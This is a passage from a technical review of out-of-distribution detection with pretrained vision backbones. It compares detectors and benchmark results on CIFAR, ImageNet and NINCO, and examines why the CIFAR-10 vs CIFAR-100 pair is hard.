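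A strong correlation doesn't mean high scores, either. With the nearest-neighbour score, the largest CLIP model, ViT-G, reached 98.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but only 87.6 on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 84.0 on ImageNet vs NINCO. The 87.6 is eight points below the result of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 of 2021, which has about a twentieth of the parameters. The frozen features did contain the information needed for a higher score, since the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 96.3 per cent on them, compared with 73.1 for the plain version. Testing a new backbone with only one weak detector can therefore badly understate how well its features separate the datasets.

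### Frozen backbones without labels

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) also withheld the in-distribution labels. It tested 59 combinations of a frozen backbone and a task, 51 with images and eight with text. Most of the image backbones come from the DINO family, including the small, base and large versions (S, B and L) of DINOv3, its newest generation.

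Their small-image tests use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that are natively larger than the other images. Resizing everything directly to the network's input size would have made the CIFAR images look blurred and the portraits sharp, and a detector could have scored well just by detecting blur. The researchers therefore shrank every image to 32×32 pixels before enlarging it.

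They compared two detectors. The first is the label-free Mahalanobis distance $\mathrm{MD}_0$, with a small constant added to the covariance matrix so that it can be inverted. The second, ReSCOPED, examines the features locally. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the in-distribution features. The diffusion model supplies an estimate of $g(z)$, the direction and steepness with which the log density of slightly noised features rises at the point $z$. ReSCOPED then computes

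$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_z g(z)\big)},$$

the squared steepness divided by the curvature. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $g(z)=-z$ and the curvature is $d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Typical points of such a Gaussian have a squared length close to $d$, which gives them a $T$ close to 1. Real features follow some other distribution, but in-distribution images still tend to share a narrow range of values. The detector flags images whose $T$ is unusual compared with the training set.

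With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the AUROCs in per cent were as follows.

| Frozen backbone | vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | vs SVHN, Mahalanobis | vs SVHN, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.9 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 88.5 |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 89.5 | 81.9 | 76.1 | 68.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 95.2 | 89.4 | 82.9 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | 86.4 | 86.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
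| DINOv3 ViT-B | 92.3 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 97.0 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 96.9 |

As DINOv3 grows, its score on CIFAR-100 rises from 86.4 to 97.0 per cent, while its score on SVHN falls from 99.7 to 98.3. Under the normal model from the previous section, the SVHN decline corresponds to a rise in FPR95 from about 1 per cent to about 9. Sampling error at these scores is roughly a tenth of a point or less, so the choice of test images does not explain the decline. However, three sizes of one model family are too few to establish that larger networks generally get worse at rejecting digits.

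In the other direction, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Barkley and colleagues report that ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 reaches 94.3 per cent without using any CIFAR labels. They describe this as close to the fine-tuned results. It is close to the fine-tuned ViT-B/16, at 95.5 per cent, but almost four points below the fine-tuned ViT-L/16.

### When the far set is the harder one

The usual order of difficulty reverses with DINOv2. The Mahalanobis distance separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with 95.2 per cent, but from SVHN with only 82.9 per cent. With ReSCOPED, the difference grows to almost 20 points. The order also reverses with DINOv1, but SVHN remains easier with the supervised ViT-B and all three DINOv3 networks. The relative difficulty of datasets that are near or far in content therefore depends partly on the backbone.

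The same table also reports the reverse test, with SVHN as the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, where DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis distance scored 100.0 per cent to one decimal place. Both tests compare the same two kinds of test images, so reversing the sign of the SVHN detector's score would give a nearly perfect detector for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. The features therefore separate the two datasets almost completely. The highest achievable score on this pair is close to 100, and the 82.9 that Barkley and colleagues report reflects what a detector misses when it has only CIFAR-10 images to learn from.

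One plausible explanation is that the digits form a small, dense clump inside a wide cloud of CIFAR-10 images. For example, a single feature might have mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on CIFAR-10 images, but mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1 on digits. A typical digit's squared distance from the CIFAR-10 centre would then be $5^2/10^2=0.25$, well below the CIFAR-10 average of 1, so the digit would look more normal than most CIFAR-10 images do. Nearly every CIFAR-10 image, however, would be dozens of the digits' standard deviations from the digits' centre. Barkley and colleagues did not check the features for such a clump, and the local detector's even lower score suggests that the use of a single Gaussian is not the only cause of the failure.

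Some digits may also share visible features with known classes. Fort and colleagues looked at the SVHN images that their fine-tuned ViT scored as most similar to CIFAR-100. These were mainly 2s, 5s and 6s in wiggly lettering, and the closest training images were of worms.

An earlier paper, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), hints at the same reversal. It tested four ViTs on CIFAR-10 using AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. With the Mahalanobis distance, they scored between 90 and 95 per cent on SVHN and about 99 on CIFAR-100. AUPRC depends on the relative sizes of the two test sets, so this comparison is looser than one with AUROC. With the entropy of the softmax probabilities, they scored higher on SVHN, as usual, at almost 100 per cent. The paper also built its own, harder near-OOD set for CIFAR-10. Although the same networks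 had nearly saturated CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, on this set they scored only about 92 with entropy and between 73 and 81 with the Mahalanobis distance.

### Whether the detector still matters

Barkley and colleagues average over nine small-image pairs, which hides most of this variation. For DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis distance, seven of the nine pairs score 99.7 per cent or more. Nearly all the differences between backbones come from the two pairs in the table above. To check that their conclusions did not depend on saturated tests, they added ImageNet-200, the 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, against the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO. They fed these images to the network at 224×224 pixels, without first resizing them to 32×32.

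| DINOv3 backbone | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED | Gap between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.4 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-B | 79.5 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 3.7 |
| ViT-L | 86.5 | 85.5 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 0.5 |

Scores rise steeply with backbone size, by about 15 points on SSB-hard and 21 on NINCO for the Mahalanobis distance, but remain far from saturated. The gap between the detectors shrinks as the backbone grows, although the leading detector changes. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones improve, and their text experiments support this.

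The claim seems too broad. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the gap between the same two detectors grows from 0.3 points with the small DINOv3 to 1.4 with the large one. With CLIP's ViT-G, which is six times the size of a ViT-L, the two versions of the Mahalanobis distance differ by 23 points on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. Those versions use labels, so they are outside the label-free setting, but a strong backbone clearly doesn't make every reasonable detector equally good. The ImageNet-200 results support the narrower claim that two particular label-free detectors converge on two near-OOD pairs within one family of networks.

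### Why stronger backbones might help

The usual explanation has three steps. First, a network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of things places images of the same class close together and images of different classes further apart. The within-class covariance $\Sigma$ used in the Mahalanobis distance therefore becomes small in most directions.

Because of the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, an outlier's shift adds much more to the squared Mahalanobis distance along a direction in which known images barely vary. Suppose features have 768 dimensions, as in a ViT-B, and in-distribution images follow a Gaussian distribution. Their squared distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. Outliers with the same spread, shifted by two units along a direction with standard deviation 1, gain only 4 on average, which gives an AUROC of about 53 per cent. If training reduces the standard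 deviation along that direction to 0.2, the same shift amounts to ten standard deviations and adds 100, which raises the AUROC to about 95 per cent.

Tighter classes can also help a detector that doesn't use labels. With ten classes, the differences between class centres spread the pooled features in at most nine directions. In all other directions, tighter classes reduce the spread of the pooled features.

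The third step explains why an outlier would be displaced. A network trained only on CIFAR-100 needs just enough features to tell those 100 classes apart. It can recognise a streetcar by windows and a road, but this shortcut fails when the image shows a saloon car. A network pretrained on thousands of classes had to keep features that distinguish one vehicle from another, so a car differs from every known class in those features.

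Researchers have measured only parts of this account. Fort and colleagues plotted the features of two CIFAR-100 classes (sunflowers and turtles) and one CIFAR-10 class (automobiles) in two dimensions. In a small network trained from scratch, the three groups overlapped. In a ViT that was only pretrained, the classes separated, but the automobiles did not get clearly higher outlier scores. After fine-tuning, the two CIFAR-100 classes formed distinct clusters and the automobiles lay far outside both. These plots illustrate the first step, but they cover only three of the 110 classes. Fort and colleagues offer the point about shortcuts as an intuition and did not test it.

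Barkley and colleagues plotted the distribution of detector scores for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 as DINOv3 model size increases. The outliers moved outwards, as the account predicts. The in-distribution scores also spread out, but separation improved because the outliers moved further. This comparison measures how far outliers lie from the centre, but not their directions or how tight the individual classes are.

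Ren and colleagues' analysis by direction suggests the opposite, since they found the useful differences in the directions of greatest variance. Large pretrained networks may behave differently. Testing this would require repeating the analysis across a series of backbones and also measuring the spread of the classes.

### Better classifiers that detect worse

Better features do not explain everything, because a more accurate network can be a worse detector. Xiong, Xu and Yao, in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, a conference paper from 2025, found a clear example in torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models that has two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture, both trained on ImageNet-1K. The newer training recipe raised accuracy from 76.2 to 80.9 per cent, but the average AUROC over near and far sets fell from 83.0 to 72.8 with the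 maximum logit as the detector (a logit is a class score before the softmax turns it into a probability).

To find the cause, they trained smaller networks from scratch on ImageNet-200 and added one part of the new recipe at a time. Longer training, a different weight decay, weight averaging and two ways of distorting the images had little effect. The damage came from label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability of about 0.9 for the correct class instead of 1, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Adding mixup alone raised accuracy from 86.4 to 86.9 per cent but lowered the AUROC from 87.0 to 84.0.

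Both techniques lower the largest logit more for in-distribution images than for outliers. Suppose an in-distribution image has a top logit of 20 and an outlier has one of 15. If the first falls by 40 per cent and the second by 15 per cent, they end up at 12 and 12.75, so the outlier now has the higher logit. Xiong and colleagues confirmed that most of the harm comes from the last layer by retraining only that layer of the newer ResNet-50 without the two techniques. The AUROC recovered to 83.1 while accuracy stayed at 80.3.

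Detectors that work on features were barely affected. The nearest-neighbour score fell from 80.6 per cent with the old weights to 79.9 with the new ones. That limits the objection, since most recent results with frozen backbones use features. But even for these detectors, almost five points of extra accuracy did not improve detection, so the correlation found among CLIP models does not hold in general.

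Fine-tuning is another way to improve a classifier, and its benefit also depends on the test. Adaloglou and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with frozen ones on which they had trained only a linear classifier. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised a ViT-L's score from 89.8 to 97.9 per cent. On ImageNet vs NINCO, it lowered the score of the same type of network from 95.2 to 91.3 per cent, and two other architectures also scored lower. The CIFAR comparison used different detectors before and after fine-tuning, so the size of that gain is uncertain. For ImageNet, they used public fine-tuned weights and a detector based on logits, so the training recipes may account for some of the drop.

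*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with DINOv2, whose performance fell on three of four outlier sets after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

They also compared six frozen backbones of ViT-B size, with ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour detector was the best by a wide margin, but its average FPR95 was still 29.3 per cent on iNaturalist, Textures and the scene sets SUN and Places. Under the normal model, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 94. These four sets are supposed to be easier than ImageNet-O and NINCO, which Zhao and colleagues call challenging, yet the average FPR95 on those two was only 8.9 per cent.

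This looks like a second reversal of near and far, but both figures are questionable. Places and Textures contain many images of ImageNet classes, which inflate the 29.3. The 8.9 is surprisingly low, given that Barkley and colleagues got an AUROC of about 80 on ImageNet-200 vs NINCO with a DINOv3 of the same size, equivalent to an FPR95 of nearly 70. The detectors and the in-distribution classes differ, but the gap is very large, so the 8.9 needs an independent check.

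*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues, gives a more general reason to doubt that scale will solve out-of-distribution detection. A feature-based detector measures how far an image is from the training images in feature space, but an image can be close to them without showing any known class. Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch. DINOv2's difficulty with house numbers fits this argument well.

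Adaloglou and colleagues deliberately constructed an extreme case by altering the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each in 250 small steps, so that CLIP ViT-G's features for each image moved towards those of a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image. A deer, for example, took on the features of an apple while still looking like a deer. The nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 fell from 87.6 per cent to 50.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Because these images were altered to mislead the network, the result doesn't predict scores on natural images. But it is evidence that pretraining on two billion captioned images doesn't give a network features that depend only on what a picture shows.

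## How much of the gain comes from having seen the outlier classes

A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has almost certainly learned to label cars, frogs and ships before it is tested on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. CLIP's web training images must include plenty of them too. In both cases, the detector has to reject CIFAR-10's classes as unknown even though the pretrained model has almost certainly seen them.

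Such a test arguably no longer measures what it was built to measure. Outlier sets stand in for things that nobody anticipated. If the backbone has already learned to recognize cars, a high score shows that it can tell cars from pickup trucks, which is ordinary recognition, but gives little evidence that it can detect an object it wasn't trained on. Larger pretraining sets make this worse because they leave fewer objects that are new to the network, so scores could rise with scale even if networks got no better at detecting unfamiliar objects. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-O, advised researchers to train only on ImageNet-1K's classes because the test "becomes trivial" for models trained on the full ImageNet collection, the source of its outliers.

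Using a network that has seen the outlier classes can be defended on the grounds that "out-of-distribution" describes an image's relation to the task, not to everything the network has seen. A system that sorts pictures into CIFAR-100's classes has to reject a car whether or not cars appeared in its backbone's pretraining data, and its owner has no reason to discard what the backbone learned from them. The people in Fort and colleagues' human test scored 96 per cent after a lifetime of seeing cars, and few people would call that cheating. Broad knowledge also helps with the inputs a system is most likely to receive. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that a web application may well receive images like those in web-scraped pretraining data. A test that excluded such knowledge would impose a limitation that the system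 doesn't have in deployment.

The reply seems right about which backbone to use, but a score of 96 per cent on cars and frogs still may not predict how well a detector finds a new kind of factory defect that no pretraining set covers.

The forecast about ImageNet-O was too strong, because a network can have the outlier classes in its pretraining set and still accept many of their images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested three backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Even with the best of 21 detectors for each backbone, FPR95 was between 32 and 38 per cent. Contamination accounts for some of this, since about a fifth of ImageNet-O images show ImageNet-1K classes. Fine-tuning may also have erased some of what the networks knew about the other classes. On this pair, as on ImageNet vs NINCO, Adaloglou and colleagues found a lower AUROC for the fine-tuned ViT-L than for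 the frozen one (92.1 against 95.3 per cent).

### Pretraining with and without labels

Fort and colleagues tested how much of their gain came from pretraining with labels. They fine-tuned a self-supervised DINO network and a label-supervised ViT of the same size on CIFAR-100, stopping the ViT early so that both had about the same classification accuracy (89.0 and 88.7 per cent). On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance gave 88.8 per cent for DINO and 93.1 for the ViT. The gap was wider with MSP, which gave 81.3 per cent for DINO and 88.8 for the ViT.

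Matching the accuracies rules out the explanation that the supervised network detected outliers better because it had learned the known classes better, but it doesn't show that labels made the difference. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but Adaloglou and colleagues list the published DINO models among those trained on ImageNet-1K, and Miyai and colleagues treat them the same way. If Fort and colleagues used one of these models, the supervised ViT had also seen about eleven times as many images and twenty times as many classes. The two networks also had different pretraining recipes, and only one had its fine-tuning cut short.

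The comparison also does not remove exposure, because DINO was trained on ImageNet-1K images without their labels, and these include sports cars, frogs and many breeds of dog. The ablation therefore tests whether labelled exposure helps more than unlabelled exposure, but not whether exposure itself matters.

When the pretraining data is the same, whether a supervised or a self-supervised network does better depends on the detector. Adaloglou and colleagues compared frozen ViT-B networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, using the nearest-neighbour score, and found that the self-supervised DINO network beat the supervised one on both CIFAR pairs. Miyai and colleagues also pretrained every network on ImageNet-1K, but they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features and scored images with MSP. They tested CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and against ImageNet-30, a set of images from 30 ImageNet-1K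 classes, leaving out any classes that overlapped with the known ones. Their results for a small ViT, in per cent, include iBOT, another self-supervised method.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | vs CIFAR-10, MSP | vs ImageNet-30, MSP | vs ImageNet-30, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.7 | 75.7 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| iBOT | 78.5 | 74.4 | 55.5 | 99.95 |
| DINO | 76.5 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 100.0 |

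All three networks had seen the ImageNet-30 classes, but with MSP only the supervised one benefited, and the other two scored close to chance. A CLIP ViT-B/16 also did poorly, scoring 68.0 per cent against ImageNet-30 compared with 93.4 per cent for a supervised network of the same design, even though CLIP classified CIFAR-100 slightly better.

Miyai and colleagues explain this by where the outliers land in feature space. Supervised pretraining pulls images of the same class together, so a familiar outlier class forms a compact group, likely outside the regions assigned to the known classes. Self-supervised pretraining does not do this, so the outliers are scattered and some fall inside those regions. This explanation is plausible, but they illustrate it with a drawing and did not measure the scatter.

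The near-perfect nearest-neighbour scores may reflect differences in blur rather than information already in the features. Barkley and colleagues avoided this shortcut by first shrinking every image to the same size. Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR photographs sevenfold in each direction, whereas the ImageNet photographs were already sharp. With Caltech-101, a set of ordinary-sized photographs, as the in-distribution set, the same method scored between 96 and 99 per cent.

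The small gap between the networks on CIFAR-10 also raises the question of what counts as having seen an outlier. Miyai and colleagues classify the CIFAR pairs as unfamiliar to ImageNet networks because the images are small and look very different from ImageNet's. By that standard, the objection about prior exposure doesn't apply to CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. But a network that has learned to recognise cars in sharp photographs can probably recognise many of them in blurred ones, so a new image style only partly removes the advantage of having seen the class.

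### Taking the classes out of pretraining

The direct test would be to remove the outlier classes from the pretraining data and measure how far the score falls. Several studies have come close to doing this.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that pretraining on downsampled ImageNet clearly improved detection for CIFAR-100, even though none of the outlier sets contained ImageNet images. Memorised test images therefore can't explain the gain, but seeing other photographs of the outlier classes during pretraining could still have helped.

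Bitterwolf and colleagues split the NINCO outliers into 55 classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k and nine that don't. Most models and detectors did better on the 55, as the objection predicts. But backbones pretrained only on ImageNet-21k gave the best detectors for both groups, and a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance came first in both, so their advantage can't depend entirely on having learned the outlier's label. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and nine classes are very few. A class missing from the label list may also appear in the pretraining photographs under a broader name. One check would be to test a network trained only on ImageNet-1K. If it also does better on the 55 by the same margin, having seen those classes in pretraining is not the reason.

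*OpenPatch* (2023), which deals with three-dimensional shapes, repeated its pretraining without any class that matched or resembled one in the test or in the set of known examples, and performance fell slightly. The paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set. That may be right, but the experiment removed classes related to the known ones as well as those related to the outliers, and a fair comparison would need a second network pretrained with the same number of unrelated shapes removed instead.

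Removing an outlier class from a later stage of training can instead raise detection scores. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, audited a document benchmark in which memos served as outliers, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's sample of normal documents included them. One detector scored 32.6 per cent, well below chance. After he retrained the network without memos and removed them from the sample, it scored 91.1 per cent. The first score was low because memos had been treated as normal, so it isn't evidence that pretraining on a class harms detection. Saying that a model has seen a class can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether the class appeared in pretraining or among the examples of normal data.

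None of these studies establishes how much of the gain on the CIFAR or ImageNet pairs comes from having seen the outlier classes in pretraining. That would take at least three networks of the same design, one pretrained on everything, one on everything except the outlier classes and their close relatives, and one on everything except an equally large set of unrelated classes. If the last two scored alike, having seen those particular outlier classes would matter little. Pretraining takes a lot of compute, and the outlier classes would be hard to remove from unlabelled web images, which may be why researchers have mostly varied the information given to the detector instead.

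### A few outlier images

In the original version of outlier exposure, from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the network trains on a large set of extra images with nothing in common with the outliers in the test. Fort and colleagues dropped that separation. They took a handful of training images from each outlier class in the test and trained a simple classifier on the backbone's features with $K$ known classes and $O$ outlier classes. The score is the total probability of the known classes:

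$$s_{\text{OE}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y=k\mid x).$$

With one image from each CIFAR-10 class, the training set has ten outliers and 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. The method repeats each outlier 500 times so each outlier class has the same weight in training as a CIFAR-100 class. All AUROCs below are percentages and are for the hybrid of a ResNet-50 and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Images per outlier class | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
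|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.70 | 94.4 | 98.96 |
| 2 | 92.9 | 99.02 | 95.1 | 99.11 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.46 | 96.4 | 99.29 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.67 | 97.4 | 99.50 |

The same fine-tuned backbone had scored 96.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 with the Mahalanobis distance and no outlier images. Using ten outlier images in total raised the score to 98.7 per cent, and using a hundred raised it to 99.46. Under the normal model, these scores correspond to FPR95 values of about 19, 7 and 2.5 per cent. Some of the first improvement may come from the change of detector, since the classifier replaced the Mahalanobis distance when outlier images were introduced.

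Fine-tuning raised the score more than the outlier images did. Without fine-tuning, a hundred outlier images per class gave a lower score than one per class did with it. Fine-tuning used only CIFAR-100 images and labels, so it taught the network nothing directly about CIFAR-10's classes. Exposure to those classes during pretraining can't fully explain the high scores, because the network without fine-tuning had the same exposure and scored much lower with the same ten examples.

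Fort and colleagues defend the method on practical grounds. A team that needs a very reliable detector may be willing to collect some known outliers, and a system under regular retraining can add each outlier it catches to its next training set. These are good reasons to use the method, but the test then contains only classes that the detector saw in training, so the task is close to ordinary classification with 110 classes. The score of 99.46 per cent does not measure how well the detector would recognise an eleventh outlier class that it had not seen.

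### Outlier names without images

CLIP compares images with text, so it can use the names of the outlier classes, a weaker hint than example images. Fort and colleagues gave a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) the names of the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes, converted its image-text similarities into probabilities over all 110 names, and summed those for the CIFAR-100 names. The model was given no CIFAR training images.

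| Dataset pair | In-distribution names only | With outlier names |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 96.90 | 99.95 |

(Their introduction gives the first result as 94.8, but the table has 94.68.) For SVHN, the only outlier name was the word "number".

The two CIFAR directions necessarily get exactly the same AUROC when the class names of both datasets are included, because the probabilities of the two lists add up to one. Swapping the datasets reverses both the ranking of the images and which images count as outliers, so the AUROC doesn't change. Without the outlier names, the two directions differed by almost 20 points. Including the names removes the asymmetry between a known set and an unknown one, and so removes much of what makes out-of-distribution detection hard.

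A model can reach such a score without the outlier names. Adaloglou and colleagues gave the much larger CLIP ViT-G only the CIFAR-100 names and got 94.2 per cent using the highest softmax probability. The score rose to 97.1 per cent when they gave each training image its best-matching name as a provisional label, trained a linear layer on these labels, and applied the relative Mahalanobis distance to the layer's output. Greater scale and a better detector made up for the missing names. However, the larger model had probably seen even more cars and frogs in pretraining, so this result doesn't answer the objection about pretraining.

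A user who can't name the outliers can still give CLIP an alternative to the known classes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) added the phrase "a photo of something" to the descriptions of the known classes. This phrase contains no information about the test's outliers, so a real system could use it.

### Choosing which alternatives to consider

Rozumnyi and colleagues varied only the list of outlier names. Their outliers were the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1K, which come from ImageNet's validation set but show none of its 1,000 classes. They used eight image-text models, including SigLIP2-g, a CLIP-like model with 1.9 billion parameters.

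For an image with feature vector $h(x)$ and a name with text vector $t$, both scaled to length 1, the similarity is

$$a(x,t)=\exp\!\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot t}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=0.01.$$

With $K$ in-distribution names $t_k$ and $M$ negative labels $\hat t_m$, which are names of things to reject, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}a(x,t_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}a(x,t_k)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}a(x,\hat t_m)}.$$

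One of the images that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray actually shows a fish called a Denison barb. Suppose the image's cosine similarity is 0.30 with "electric ray" and far lower with every other name on the list. The score is then close to 1 and the detector accepts the image. If someone adds "Denison barb" to the negative labels and its similarity to the image is 0.32, the new label gets $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times the weight of "electric ray", and the score drops to about 0.12.

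The formula ranks images by the first sum divided by the second, which has the same form as the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The negative labels serve as a guess, in words, at $p_{\text{out}}$, which an ordinary detector lacks.

For the WordNet list, the method keeps the 5,000 entries in that dictionary database that are least similar to ImageNet's class names. For the "siblings" list, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.4 to name 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, such as other breeds or species. The last list consists of the outliers' true labels. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

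| Negative labels | Number of labels | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best ordinary detector | 0 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| WordNet | 5,000 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Generated siblings | about 19,600 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Siblings and WordNet | about 24,600 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| True labels | 522 | 6.0 | 13.8 |

SigLIP2-g accepts about 450 of the 655 outliers with WordNet labels, 336 with sibling labels and 39 with the true labels. The image features are the same in every row, so they must already distinguish most of these outliers from ImageNet's classes. The detector lacked a list containing the right alternative. WordNet entries chosen for being unlike ImageNet's classes will rarely include a fish that looks like an electric ray. The number of labels alone doesn't explain the siblings' advantage, because adding WordNet's 5,000 labels to the sibling labels gained nothing on average,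 and seven of the eight models did worse with 10,000 WordNet labels than with 5,000.

Balachandran's results are consistent with this. He looked for cases in which a linear classifier trained with outlier labels separates the two groups almost perfectly while the best ordinary detector scores below 65 per cent. Only one of 24 standard pairings of datasets and networks, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, met both conditions. He designed the test to find leaked classes but attributes this result to the difficulty of the pair.

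The true-label condition isn't a usable detector, because its list comes from the test answers. Someone running a real system doesn't know which 522 classes will turn up, and if they did, they could add them to the classifier. The condition also makes the features look better, because the annotators kept only outliers they could name. The true list is both complete and short, whereas the sibling list includes thousands of names that match nothing in the test and that genuine ImageNet images may match by mistake. Adding the 522 true names to the sibling list would show how much of the 45-point gap between 51.3 and 6.0 comes from missing names alone.

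Pretraining exposure probably supplied the features that make the 6.0 result possible, since captioned web images cover a huge range of animals and objects. But having seen the outlier classes was not enough to make this test easy, because the same model accepted 71.8 per cent of the outliers when it had only ImageNet's class names to go on.

A list that works for one outlier set can fail badly on another. Averaged over the eight models, WordNet labels gave an FPR95 of 1.2 per cent on the iNaturalist plants and siblings gave 40.4, but siblings did better on Fi-ImageNet-1K. On NINCO the combined list was best, at 40.7 per cent, though the true labels reached 5.3. Asking for more siblings has mixed effects. Going from 5 to 60 per class lowered FPR95 on NINCO from 49.9 to 40.6 per cent, but on Fi-ImageNet-1K it levelled off near 59 at 20 to 40 siblings and rose to 60.9 with every name the language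 model had produced.

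## Why CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart

Fort and colleagues looked through the CIFAR-10 images that their fine-tuned Vision Transformer scored as most like CIFAR-100. The top two were a fox mislabelled "cat" and a kangaroo mislabelled "deer". Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector correctly accepted these images, but the test counted them as errors. The next images were automobiles and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars.

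Vehicles are also hard to tell apart when the datasets swap roles. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and inspected the CIFAR-100 images most likely to be misclassified as in-distribution. The network could not separate pickup trucks and buses from the automobiles and trucks in its training data.

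### Similar classes, overlapping definitions and wrong labels

The two papers point to the following relations between classes.

| CIFAR-10 class | CIFAR-100 class | Source of the confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | Pickup truck | Similar vehicles, although the definitions keep them apart |
| Automobile | Bus | Both classes contain vans |
| Automobile, truck | Streetcar | Similar vehicles |
| Truck | Tractor | At least one tractor has the label "truck" |
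| Cat | Fox | At least one fox has the label "cat" |
| Deer | Kangaroo | At least one kangaroo has the label "deer" |
| Cat, dog | Leopard | Similar animals |

A pickup truck is a hard but fair outlier for CIFAR-10. The truck class is supposed to contain only big trucks, so a better detector could correctly reject a pickup. But Fort and colleagues found many vans in CIFAR-10's automobile class, and CIFAR-100's bus class has vans too. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 therefore learns that some vans are in-distribution, and there is no good reason for it to reject a similar van from CIFAR-10. The test's labels for the fox and the kangaroo are wrong.

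CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no labels in common, but some kinds of vehicle appear in both. Winkens and colleagues call the two sets of classes "mutually exclusive", while *FlowCon* (2024), a paper on another detection method, refers to "shared classes".

Fort and colleagues show examples of wrong labels but don't count them. Their fine-tuned ViT-L/16 scored 98.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, 2 points short of perfect. To explain that gap, the formula for a contaminated test requires about 400 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to score exactly like genuine CIFAR-100 images. If all of them were vehicles, they would make up one in five of the 2,000 test automobiles and trucks. That many ambiguous vans is conceivable, but 400 outright mistakes like the fox seems far too many.

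### Small pictures from the same source

A CIFAR image is 32×32 pixels. A van that fills half the width is 16 pixels across, so a row of passenger windows or an open cargo bed can be hard to make out. Enlarging the image to 224×224 for a network adds no detail. Fort and colleagues say that the low resolution makes the vehicle classes even harder to distinguish. The resolution can't be a severe limit for most images, though, because the same ViT-L/16 correctly classifies 94.7 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images, a task that includes telling maples from oaks.

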